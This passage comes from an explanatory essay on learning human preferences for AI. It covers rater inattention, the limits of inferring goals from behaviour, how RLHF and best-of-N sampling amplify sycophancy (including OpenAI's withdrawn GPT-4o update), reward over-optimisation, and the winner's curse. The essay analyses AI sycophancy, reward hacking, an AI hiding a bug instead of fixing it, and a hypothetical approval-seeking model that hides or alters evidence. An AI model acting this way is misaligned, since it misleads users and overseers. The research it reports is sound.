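Xing proves that for any set of true scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults makes the formula match the observed choices exactly. The developer therefore can't work out which row is right by using a larger reward model or collecting more choices of the same kind. If the developer could rule out defaults, the majority in each pair would choose the response with the higher true score, though the size of the gap would remain unknown. Randomising which response appears on the left removes one default but leaves others, such as a liking for familiar formats.

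Even with no defaults and a known level of attention, careless judgements are much less informative than careful ones. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two responses is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and the true gap is 1. The developer needs at least 4 judgements at full attention (a = 1) and at least 325 at a tenth of that. The number needed grows roughly with 1/a², so getting people to read more carefully can help more than hiring many more of them. Eckman and colleagues report that survey takers who rushed slowed down when the survey gave them feedback about their speed, and that the feedback didn't make them quit early.

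A "don't know" button may help less, because a rater who overlooks a false claim has no reason to feel unsure. When researchers offered one in a labelling experiment, fewer than 3% of labellers chose it and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

### Reading times, eyes and mouse movements

If choices alone can't distinguish a close call from an overlooked difference, other records of the rater's behaviour might. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gaps. For the same gap, the most sensitive participant's log-odds of choosing correctly were six times the least sensitive participant's. At the smallest gap, those log-odds correspond to choosing correctly about 94% and 61% of the time, respectively.

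A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the gap, but the time people took to choose gave some. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, although they may have looked longer because they were already leaning toward it. Judging angles is much simpler than judging an essay, and a quick verdict on an essay could mean either that the difference was obvious or that the rater didn't read it.

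Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected similar records for chatbots. They had 59 crowdworkers question language models and judge the answers, while the website logged mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. The workers concentrated on the early part of an answer, read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and sometimes barely read at all.

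Reward models given only the text predicted about 55% of the choices between two answers, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%. The researchers picked the most useful features from the full dataset before testing, which may have inflated the 64% figure. The models were predicting the recorded choice, which can differ from what a person would prefer on a full reading. If someone chooses an answer because it was the only one they read, a model with gaze data can predict that choice without learning which answer they would have preferred after reading both. Distinguishing the choice from that preference would require a standard other than the recorded choice, such as the same person's verdict after more time.

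### What people click on and what they endorse

People can also pay full attention to something and wish they hadn't. Social media companies rank posts mostly by predicted *engagement*, which includes replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering. If a user lingers on an angry post, the ranking algorithm treats this as a sign that they want more of the same.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted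 to see tweets like it.

The differences below are in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the algorithm's selection scored higher than the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
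| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet in Twitter's own randomised experiments, the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues didn't log clicks, so their study can't show that the same person lingered on a tweet and then said they didn't want it. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

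The researchers then simulated a third selection of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The twenty or so tweets, half of them picked for engagement, may have included few civil posts by opponents. Still, a developer who switches from clicks to stated wishes can't assume the result will be even-handed.

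People's stated wishes may not be their true ones either. Someone who lingers on angry posts but says they don't want them may be failing to act on a real wish, or may be giving the answer that sounds better. To decide which, the developer needs a view about when the person is making a mistake.

### Goals or mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this view can't come from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. Behaviour is then p(R). They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

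Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later orders fast food anyway, fits all of these descriptions:

| What Alice wants | How she turns wants into actions | What an assistant serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Plans sensibly, but gives in when hungry | Refuse the order |
| Ill health | Mistakes every goal for its opposite, then plans as in the row above | Add a dessert |
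| In each situation, exactly what she does | Always takes the action she wants most at that moment | Place the order |
| In each situation, anything but what she does | Always takes the action she wants least | Stop her from doing anything she tries to do |
| Nothing | Acts from fixed habits, whatever she wants | Anything at all |

The same trick works for any reward function, because some planner always ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under at least one reward function that fits that behaviour. Watching Alice in more situations doesn't help, because each description can account for whatever she does in them.

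The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If two theories will always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The five descriptions of Alice also make identical predictions about her, but the last column shows that it matters to an assistant which one is right.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

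When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and most of the descriptions of Alice look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour has 10,000 lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her must together produce that behaviour, so their combined length can't be much less than 10,000 lines. The last three descriptions come very close to this minimum. For example, "she wants exactly what she does" needs only the 10,000-line program plus a few lines that give a reward of 1 to whatever action the program outputs.

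The sensible description must also specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, because judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of questions. If they are right, a preference for simplicity counts against the sensible description. They present this as a conjecture, since no one can measure the length of a sensible description without first having one.

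The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning "wants health" into "wants ill health" and reversing the planner takes only a few extra lines of code, so simplicity is almost no help in telling a person's goals from their exact opposite. Both results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible description of Alice, but they would have to know that description already.

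### Which assumptions are enough?

People often infer what others want, and they often agree in these inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that don't come from observation. They hope a few such *normative assumptions* would let a system learn the rest from data.

Some of these assumptions are modest. If people generally serve their goals better than chance, we can rule out that Alice wants ill health or wants to avoid everything she does. But she might still want fast food whenever she orders it. To rule that out, a developer could assume that requests people make in advance, when they aren't hungry, are better evidence of their goals than orders they place on impulse. Many people would accept this assumption for food, but fewer might accept it for a cautious person who surprises everyone by falling in love.

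The usual assumption, also made in the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose well apart from random errors. This can work when people know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers at Google inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The assumption suits travellers because they mostly want to reach their destinations, and they make many similar trips. It fails when errors are systematic. If Alice gives in to fast food every evening, a system that allows only for random errors will infer that she wants it.

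*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that observing people in several environments can reduce the remaining ambiguity if the developer knows how people turn goals into actions. In Alice's case, the developer doesn't know how she turns her goals into actions.

Even if we know exactly what a person believes, their choices may not show what they want. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a person can't tell two outcomes apart. Suppose an AI system reports that a program works, and the person thinks it equally likely that the system fixed the bug or hid it. Their choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. If the average is 1, the person would make the same choices whether a fix was worth 10 and a hidden bug −8, or the other way round. If they could inspect the code, they could choose between the two outcomes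 directly, which would show which one they prefer.

### Intervening instead of watching

Such changes to what people see are interventions, and *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much they can add. The paper models a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeded, and gradually favours those that seem to work. A biased user misperceives some of the results but otherwise learns correctly. The observer sees only which options the user picks.

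A user who overlooks 30% of successes but recognises every failure would see options that succeed 50% and 80% of the time as succeeding 35% and 56% of the time. An unbiased user whose options did succeed 35% and 56% of the time would behave identically. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish such users by their actions, however many actions are recorded. In their simulations, several classifiers identified the type of user correctly 50% of the time, which is chance.

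Under confirmation bias, users who already believe in an option tend to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

Here the observer can reveal the bias by intervening to make the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to identify the type of user with an error rate of at most 10%. When users remained free to switch, identification took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer than 10 forced failures on average.

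The test cannot detect a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. It is not yet known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening. All the users in these tests were simulated, with known types of bias, whereas a real person may stick with a failing option out of habit or because they justifiably believe the failures are a fluke.

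Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they think developers should never fabricate results. They recommend tests with consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. Developers may sometimes have a gentler option, because in the simulations an observer who could also see the true results learned to tell the biased user from the unbiased one without interfering. A coding assistant, for example, can often check whether its code ran and compare that with whether the user came back.

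## How does a bias in the data become a goal the model pursues?

A slight bias in people's choices can become a strong one in a trained model. Suppose users sometimes mention a false belief in their prompts, such as that unused muscle turns into fat. The starting model agrees with the belief in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. When raters compare the two kinds of response, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. After training on that reward, the policy may agree 41% of the time, 65% of the time, or nearly always, depending on how hard the developer optimises. Researchers call this kind of agreement *sycophancy*.

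### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when a behaviour becomes more common. They start from the standard objective of RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Let k = 1/β be the *optimisation strength*, so that a weaker penalty means a larger k. If the policy can take any form, the best one is

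π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(k·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's responses. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by e^(k·r) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Now let g be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other. With E₀ for an average over the starting model's responses, the behaviour's share is E₀[g] before training and E₀[g·e^(k·r)]/Z afterwards. Since Z is E₀[e^(k·r)], the difference is

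change in share = (E₀[g·e^(k·r)] − E₀[g]·E₀[e^(k·r)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

Z is always positive. The behaviour thus becomes more common exactly when it correlates, among the starting model's responses, with the exponentiated reward.

If all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses another, the odds of agreement after training are

0.20/0.80 × (0.55/0.45)^k

The last column below shows what happens if raters lean the other way.

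| Strength k | Penalty β | Agreement, raters favour it 55–45 | Agreement, raters favour correction 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 93% | under 1% |

The policy keeps moving toward whichever kind of response scores higher, rather than settling at 55%, the share of raters who prefer agreement. A developer who audited the reward model would find that it predicted raters' choices perfectly, but would learn little from this about how the policy will behave. The last column also shows that RLHF doesn't always increase sycophancy, a point *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses when discussing the result.

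The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed in only 1% of its responses, a strength of 10 would raise agreement to 7% rather than 65%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

Rewards usually vary within each group, and then the average gap is sure to give the right direction only when optimisation is weak enough. Suppose agreeing responses all score 0.2, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually good, score 1. Agreement has a much higher average, and its share rises to 28% at a strength of 3. But its share falls to 22% at a strength of 5 and below 1% at 10, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the few excellent corrections. Similarly, a few extremely flattering responses could make agreement more common even if its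 average reward were lower.

Developers can also optimise without any training. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A response wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score below it. Any of the N could be the winner, so

change in share = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

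If every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, the system corrects the user only when all N responses do. If each response has an 80% chance of correcting the user, the system agrees with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so a 55–45 lean among raters biases the output as much in this case as a 99–1 lean.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

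Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions, adding a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times as large as the smallest.

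They then let a different model answer freely and applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the system agreed with users more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others. Some match was likely from the start, because the same reward model measured the score gap and selected the responses. But the test also shows that a gap measured on responses written for the measurement predicts what happens to another model's ordinary responses. A public RLHF version of that second model was more sycophantic than the version before RLHF, which fits the theory but doesn't show which feature of its reward was responsible.

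The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. A model instructed to support the user may also write more warmly or hedge less, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or tone. Correction also scored higher on most prompts, so training on these rewards could make a model less sycophantic on many questions and more sycophantic on the rest.

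Raters may prefer agreement to the truth because they find it kinder to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second explanation matters, raters who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than raters who judge answers to other people's. This would be a case of confounding by self-written prompts.

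Suppose 70% of people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing response, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the people who wrote the prompts also do the rating, they all hold the belief, and agreement wins 70% of comparisons. If the raters are strangers, a fifth of whom hold it, agreement wins

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

A strength of 5 would raise agreement from 20% to about 95% in the first case and lower it to about 2% in the second.

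Nobody knows whether real raters behave like this, because Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A developer could test it by showing the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to randomly chosen strangers. If kindness is the main reason for the bias, both groups will make similar choices, and replacing one group with the other won't reduce it.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

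ln(m₁/m₀) / k

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the first example this is 0.20, the exact size of the bonus, and the policy stays at 20% agreement. The correction leaves the starting model's own sycophancy in place. It also requires a detector that can tell agreement from politeness, and someone has to know which beliefs are false. Strong optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. Shapira and colleagues didn't try out their version, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

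### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a product. The company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

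In its first explanation, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, described the training. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also thought that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably amplified the shift, since user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

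Changes that look harmless one at a time can together turn a bias in the data into a goal the model pursues. As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time. The main signal scores correcting responses 0.3 above agreeing ones, and two new signals each score agreeing responses 0.2 above correcting ones. The signals are added together, so correcting responses still score 0.1 higher with either new signal alone, but agreeing responses score 0.1 higher with both.

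| Signals in use | Score gap in favour of agreement | Agreement at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | −0.3 | 1% |
| Main signal and one new one | −0.1 | 8% |
| Main signal and both new ones | +0.1 | 40% |

Training with either new signal alone still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, but training with both makes it more sycophantic.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. User feedback is therefore a suspected cause, but we don't know how much of the shift it caused. The episode also fits the conjecture about self-written prompts, because the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down normally wrote the prompts themselves.

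Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model on the strength of a favourable user trial, which relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new signal. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when trial results look good.

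### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Sycophancy of this kind depends on biased feedback, but optimisation can go wrong even if the reward model's errors are purely random. A survey of research in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. This can happen even if the bidders don't overvalue the jar on average, because whoever overvalues it most tends to win. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and its counterpart for someone choosing among noisy estimates is the *optimiser's curse*.

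Suppose the true quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The errors average zero across all responses, but their average is positive among the highest-scoring ones.

| Responses to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Error |
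|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Selection helps here, since the winner really is better than an average response, but only half as much as its score suggests. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. With independent errors it becomes

average overstatement = e² × κ / √(s² + e²)

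where s is the spread of true quality, e is the spread of the errors, and κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16).

Statisticians classify such problems as *selective inference*, which means drawing conclusions from the same data used to choose which conclusions to examine. Rodemann and colleagues think empirical alignment is prone to it, because developers often derive the target from the same observations they use to fit the model. New data would avoid the problem, but collecting enough human judgements twice is expensive.

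Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect without raters. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

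Testing on new questions reveals chance errors because they don't repeat. A 55–45 lean toward agreement does repeat, so new raters from the same population would approve of the policy.

Chance errors in the reward model can also push a policy in one direction if they are larger for some kinds of response than for others. Suppose plain and florid responses are equally common and equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for plain responses and 2 for florid ones. Both styles have the same average score, but 98% of the responses that score more than 3 above that average are florid. Strong selection therefore produces mostly florid text, even though no rater preferred that style. *Decision System Engineering* cites the same effect in choosing people, where a selector who ignores the difference in noise picks too few from the group with the more reliable scores.

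A reward model is often least reliable on the kinds of response that raters seldom judged, so training can push the policy toward those responses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside language models. A straight-line model fits the historical data well, and the analyst takes the usual precautions, including random assignment of past treatments and separate samples for fitting and testing. Yet the model's top-ranked treatment lies where data are sparse, and its entire predicted benefit is illusory.

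### When more optimisation makes responses worse

In the table of winners above, true quality keeps rising with the number of responses, but in *reward over-optimisation* it peaks and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao and others described this pattern for reward models in 2023, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a more qualified claim, that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours. For example, a reward model that scores every response exactly 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-N sampling does no harm. The same paper mentions a case in which a rewritten prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the system any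 more precise at finding defects.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves how best-of-N sampling behaves under several kinds of error, assuming that true quality has upper and lower limits.

| Reward model's errors | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all responses | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace, where large errors are more common | Rises, then levels off |
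| Heavy-tailed, where extreme errors are more common still | Returns to that of a random response, after any initial gain |
| Normal, with the largest spread for poor responses | Can fall below that of a random response |

A very high score can come from an excellent response or from a huge error. When errors are normally distributed with equal spread, huge ones are so improbable that an excellent response is the better explanation, but when errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are common enough that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

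To see how often this happens with real reward models, Gui and colleagues tested 13 on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, the accuracy of the top-scoring response out of N peaked at N = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, choosing by reward was worse than choosing at random, and had lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points by N = 32. These results are reassuring about moderate selection when answers are right or wrong, but they don't cover matters of taste, and training can move a policy further than choosing among 32 responses does.

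More preference data raises the peak gain in quality, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the largest gain from best-of-N sampling on a "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, another 500-fold increase in data would add about three quarters as much as the first. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, and on that curve the second increase would add as much as the first. Neither curve accounts for a bias that the raters share.

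Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, brings the two kinds of error together by splitting the reward into true quality q and a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

As the KL penalty weakens, the spurious part can become the main influence on which responses gain probability, particularly if q and s are correlated in the preference data but not when the model is used. Gans suggests a stronger penalty where developers must train on the reward. Where objectives may change, he prefers to keep the model general and apply preferences afterwards by choosing among its responses. This makes a bias easier to undo, because the developer can replace the reward model without retraining the chatbot. But it can still amplify the bias, since choosing among 16 responses raised agreement from 20% to 97%.

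### Changed behaviour or a new goal?

A model's frequent agreement with users isn't enough to show that it is trying to win their approval. Best-of-N sampling raises the rate of agreement without changing the model's parameters, so the model can't have acquired a goal in the process. RLHF does change the parameters, but the same rise in agreement could come from a habit of endorsing whatever the user has just said.

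In the sense that matters for safety, a model has a goal if it tends to bring about the same result by different means, including in situations unlike those it met in training. A habit of agreeing and a goal of winning approval produce the same responses wherever agreement earns approval. They come apart elsewhere:

| New situation | Habit of agreeing | Goal of winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user says that they value being corrected | Agrees anyway | Corrects the user |
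| The user states no opinion but would welcome good news | Has nothing to agree with | Makes the news sound better than it is |
| While working on the user's files, the model finds evidence against the user's belief | Agrees in conversation but leaves the evidence alone | May hide or alter the evidence |

The evidence that biased feedback changes behaviour is fairly strong. Shapira and colleagues derive the change for an ideal policy and observe it under best-of-N sampling, and OpenAI saw a similar change in a product. None of this work tests whether the model pursues a goal. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict what a trained network will do with prompts unlike those in training. The experiment only counts agreeing answers to questions of a similar type.

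GPT-4o went beyond agreeing with users about facts to validating their anger and impulsive decisions, which suggests the model had learned something broader than repeating the user's opinion. But all of OpenAI's examples come from conversations with users, where a broad habit of validating people would look the same as seeking their approval. The change to the system prompt reduced much of the problem within a day. A habit that instructions can override would easily explain this, although a model seeking approval might follow such instructions too.

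Learned criteria can persist in new situations, at least in reward models. In Hwang and colleagues' robot experiment, a reward model that relied on a cube's colour did little better than guessing after the researchers swapped the colours. But a reward model only gives scores, and a policy trained on them might learn something different. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* connects over-optimisation to *emergent misalignment*, in which bad behaviour learned in one setting appears in others. The survey presents this link as an implication of its hypothesis about what a simplified reward leaves out. Even if bad behaviour does spread in this way, researchers would still need to test whether the model has a goal or a habit that generalises widely.

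Whether a model has learned a habit of agreeing or has learned to pursue approval affects which remedies will last. A penalty on agreement with false beliefs should work against the habit. But a model that pursued approval could avoid the penalty by neither endorsing a false belief nor mentioning the facts that contradict it.

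## Would written principles avoid these biases?

A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is already a small written principle, because the developer decides in advance that such agreement is wrong, no matter how many raters like it. Rodemann and colleagues want developers to rely far more on such principles. Besides the survey errors and the self-sampling argument, they cite the inconsistency of people's choices and an experiment on generated text.

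They separate empirical alignment, which is based on observed behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which is based on axioms. They also classify alignment by its timing. Alignment is *forward* if developers change the model's parameters before deployment, and *backward* if developers change them during or after deployment.

| Type | Example | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward empirical | RLHF | Against, unless strictly necessary | Biases become part of the model, and nobody can separate them out later |
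| Forward prescriptive | Training on a written constitution | For | Anyone can inspect the axioms |
| Backward empirical | People study explanations of a trained model's decisions and correct what looks wrong | For | The corrections are explicit |
| Backward prescriptive | Enforcing fixed rules on a deployed system | For | The rules are explicit |

The categories overlap in practice, as Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge for systems that keep learning. When clicks on one version of a chatbot help train the next, the data are collected after one deployment and before another. The people who study a model's explanations are also a sample, perhaps a few employees or auditors. Their corrections may be easier to see than a bias in a reward model, but they aren't necessarily more representative.

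The distinction between empirical and prescriptive approaches is also unclear. Rodemann and colleagues count statistical assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, as prescriptive, and they urge developers to state them. So a developer who names a target population and weights the raters to match it is already following part of their advice.

### The argument from transitivity

*Transitivity* is the axiom that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and will pay a dollar to swap what they have for something they prefer. Starting with z, they pay to swap it for y, then for x, then for z again, and end up with what they started with and three dollars poorer.

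Rodemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people often violated transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, even though people fully agree with it. This happens especially when the situation keeps changing and there are many options. The researchers conclude that people lose track, rather than wanting to be inconsistent. A system that copied people's choices would therefore copy their mistakes, while one built on the transitivity axiom would follow a standard they accept.

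A procedure by Jansen and others assumes that preferences are transitive while collecting them. After each answer, a program infers any other preferences that follow and skips those pairs. With well-chosen questions, ranking ten responses takes at most 25 comparisons instead of 45.

Inferring one preference from two others works well against random slips. Suppose someone's true order is x, y, z, and each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The person compares x with y, then y with z. Both answers are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, and the program infers how x compares with z only in these cases. The inference is therefore right 81 times out of 82, or about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct question.

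But if someone would answer in a circle, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, the ranking depends on the order of the questions. Asking about x and y, then y and z, puts x first, while asking about y and z, then z and x, puts y first. Both rankings look consistent because the program never asks the remaining question, which would expose the conflict.

The argument also has less force against standard RLHF than it seems to, because RLHF already imposes transitivity: a reward model's scores can't form a cycle. It applies more directly to methods that model each pair of responses separately, such as Nash learning. And consistency is a weak requirement, because a reward model that scores flattery above correction on every prompt is still transitive.

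The axiom also doesn't settle disagreements between people, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every individual is consistent. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of weak conditions. Rodemann and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive approach could avoid this result by using information beyond the rankings, such as signs of how strongly people feel. But developers would have to observe those signs in people's behaviour, and could measure them badly.

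### The experiment with GPT2-XL

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a *decoding method* picks one. Rodemann and colleagues compared two decoding methods, contrastive search and DoubleExp, on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. They used two automatic scores:

- *MAUVE*, the empirical score, measures how closely the generated texts as a whole resemble texts that people wrote.
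- *QText*, the prescriptive score, combines coherence (how probable the text is, given its opening) with diversity (how rarely it repeats phrases).

With coherence rescaled so that its highest value is 1, the formula is

QText = 100 × 2 / (1/coherence + 1/diversity)

A text needs both coherence and diversity to get a high QText score. With a coherence of 0.9, a text scores 72 if its diversity is 0.6, but only 18 if its diversity is 0.1.

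| Measure | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| QText | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Human judges, coherence | 66% | 34% |
| Human judges, fluency | 59% | 41% |

A developer who trusted the formula would have picked contrastive search, which the judges preferred, rather than DoubleExp, the best choice for producing text like human writing.

The human percentages count each tie as half a vote for both methods. For fluency, 62% of the judgements were ties, 28% favoured contrastive search and 10% favoured DoubleExp. For coherence, the figures were 36%, 48% and 16%. Contrastive search won about three quarters of the judgements that named a winner, so the direction is clear, but most judgements found no difference in fluency. (The overall fluency figure can't be quite right, because 59% is lower than the result for each of the three text collections it summarises, which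 range from 60.5% to 61%.)

Results from one old model and two decoding methods can't establish that formulas generally beat imitation. GPT2-XL was prone to repeating itself, a fault that QText penalises and that current chatbots show much less often. MAUVE can also be erratic, which is a good reason not to choose a method by a single MAUVE score. In a separate comparison of contrastive search with an adaptive version of it, the ordinary version scored 1.6 points higher when the Wikinews texts were cut off at 64 tokens, but 7.0 points lower when they were cut off at 96.

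The larger problem is that the experiment measured quality by observed human preferences, and the judges may differ from the eventual readers. If a developer had trained on those judges' preferences, as in RLHF, the data would also have favoured contrastive search. The result is evidence against copying how people write, but it is not a reason to ignore what they prefer to read.

QText isn't purely prescriptive either, because its coherence score comes from another language model, OPT, which learned from human writing. In Rodemann and colleagues' own terms, choosing a decoding method by MAUVE is backward empirical alignment, which they endorse. The experiment doesn't include forward empirical alignment, so it can't support their verdict against RLHF.

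### Principles with something to check them against

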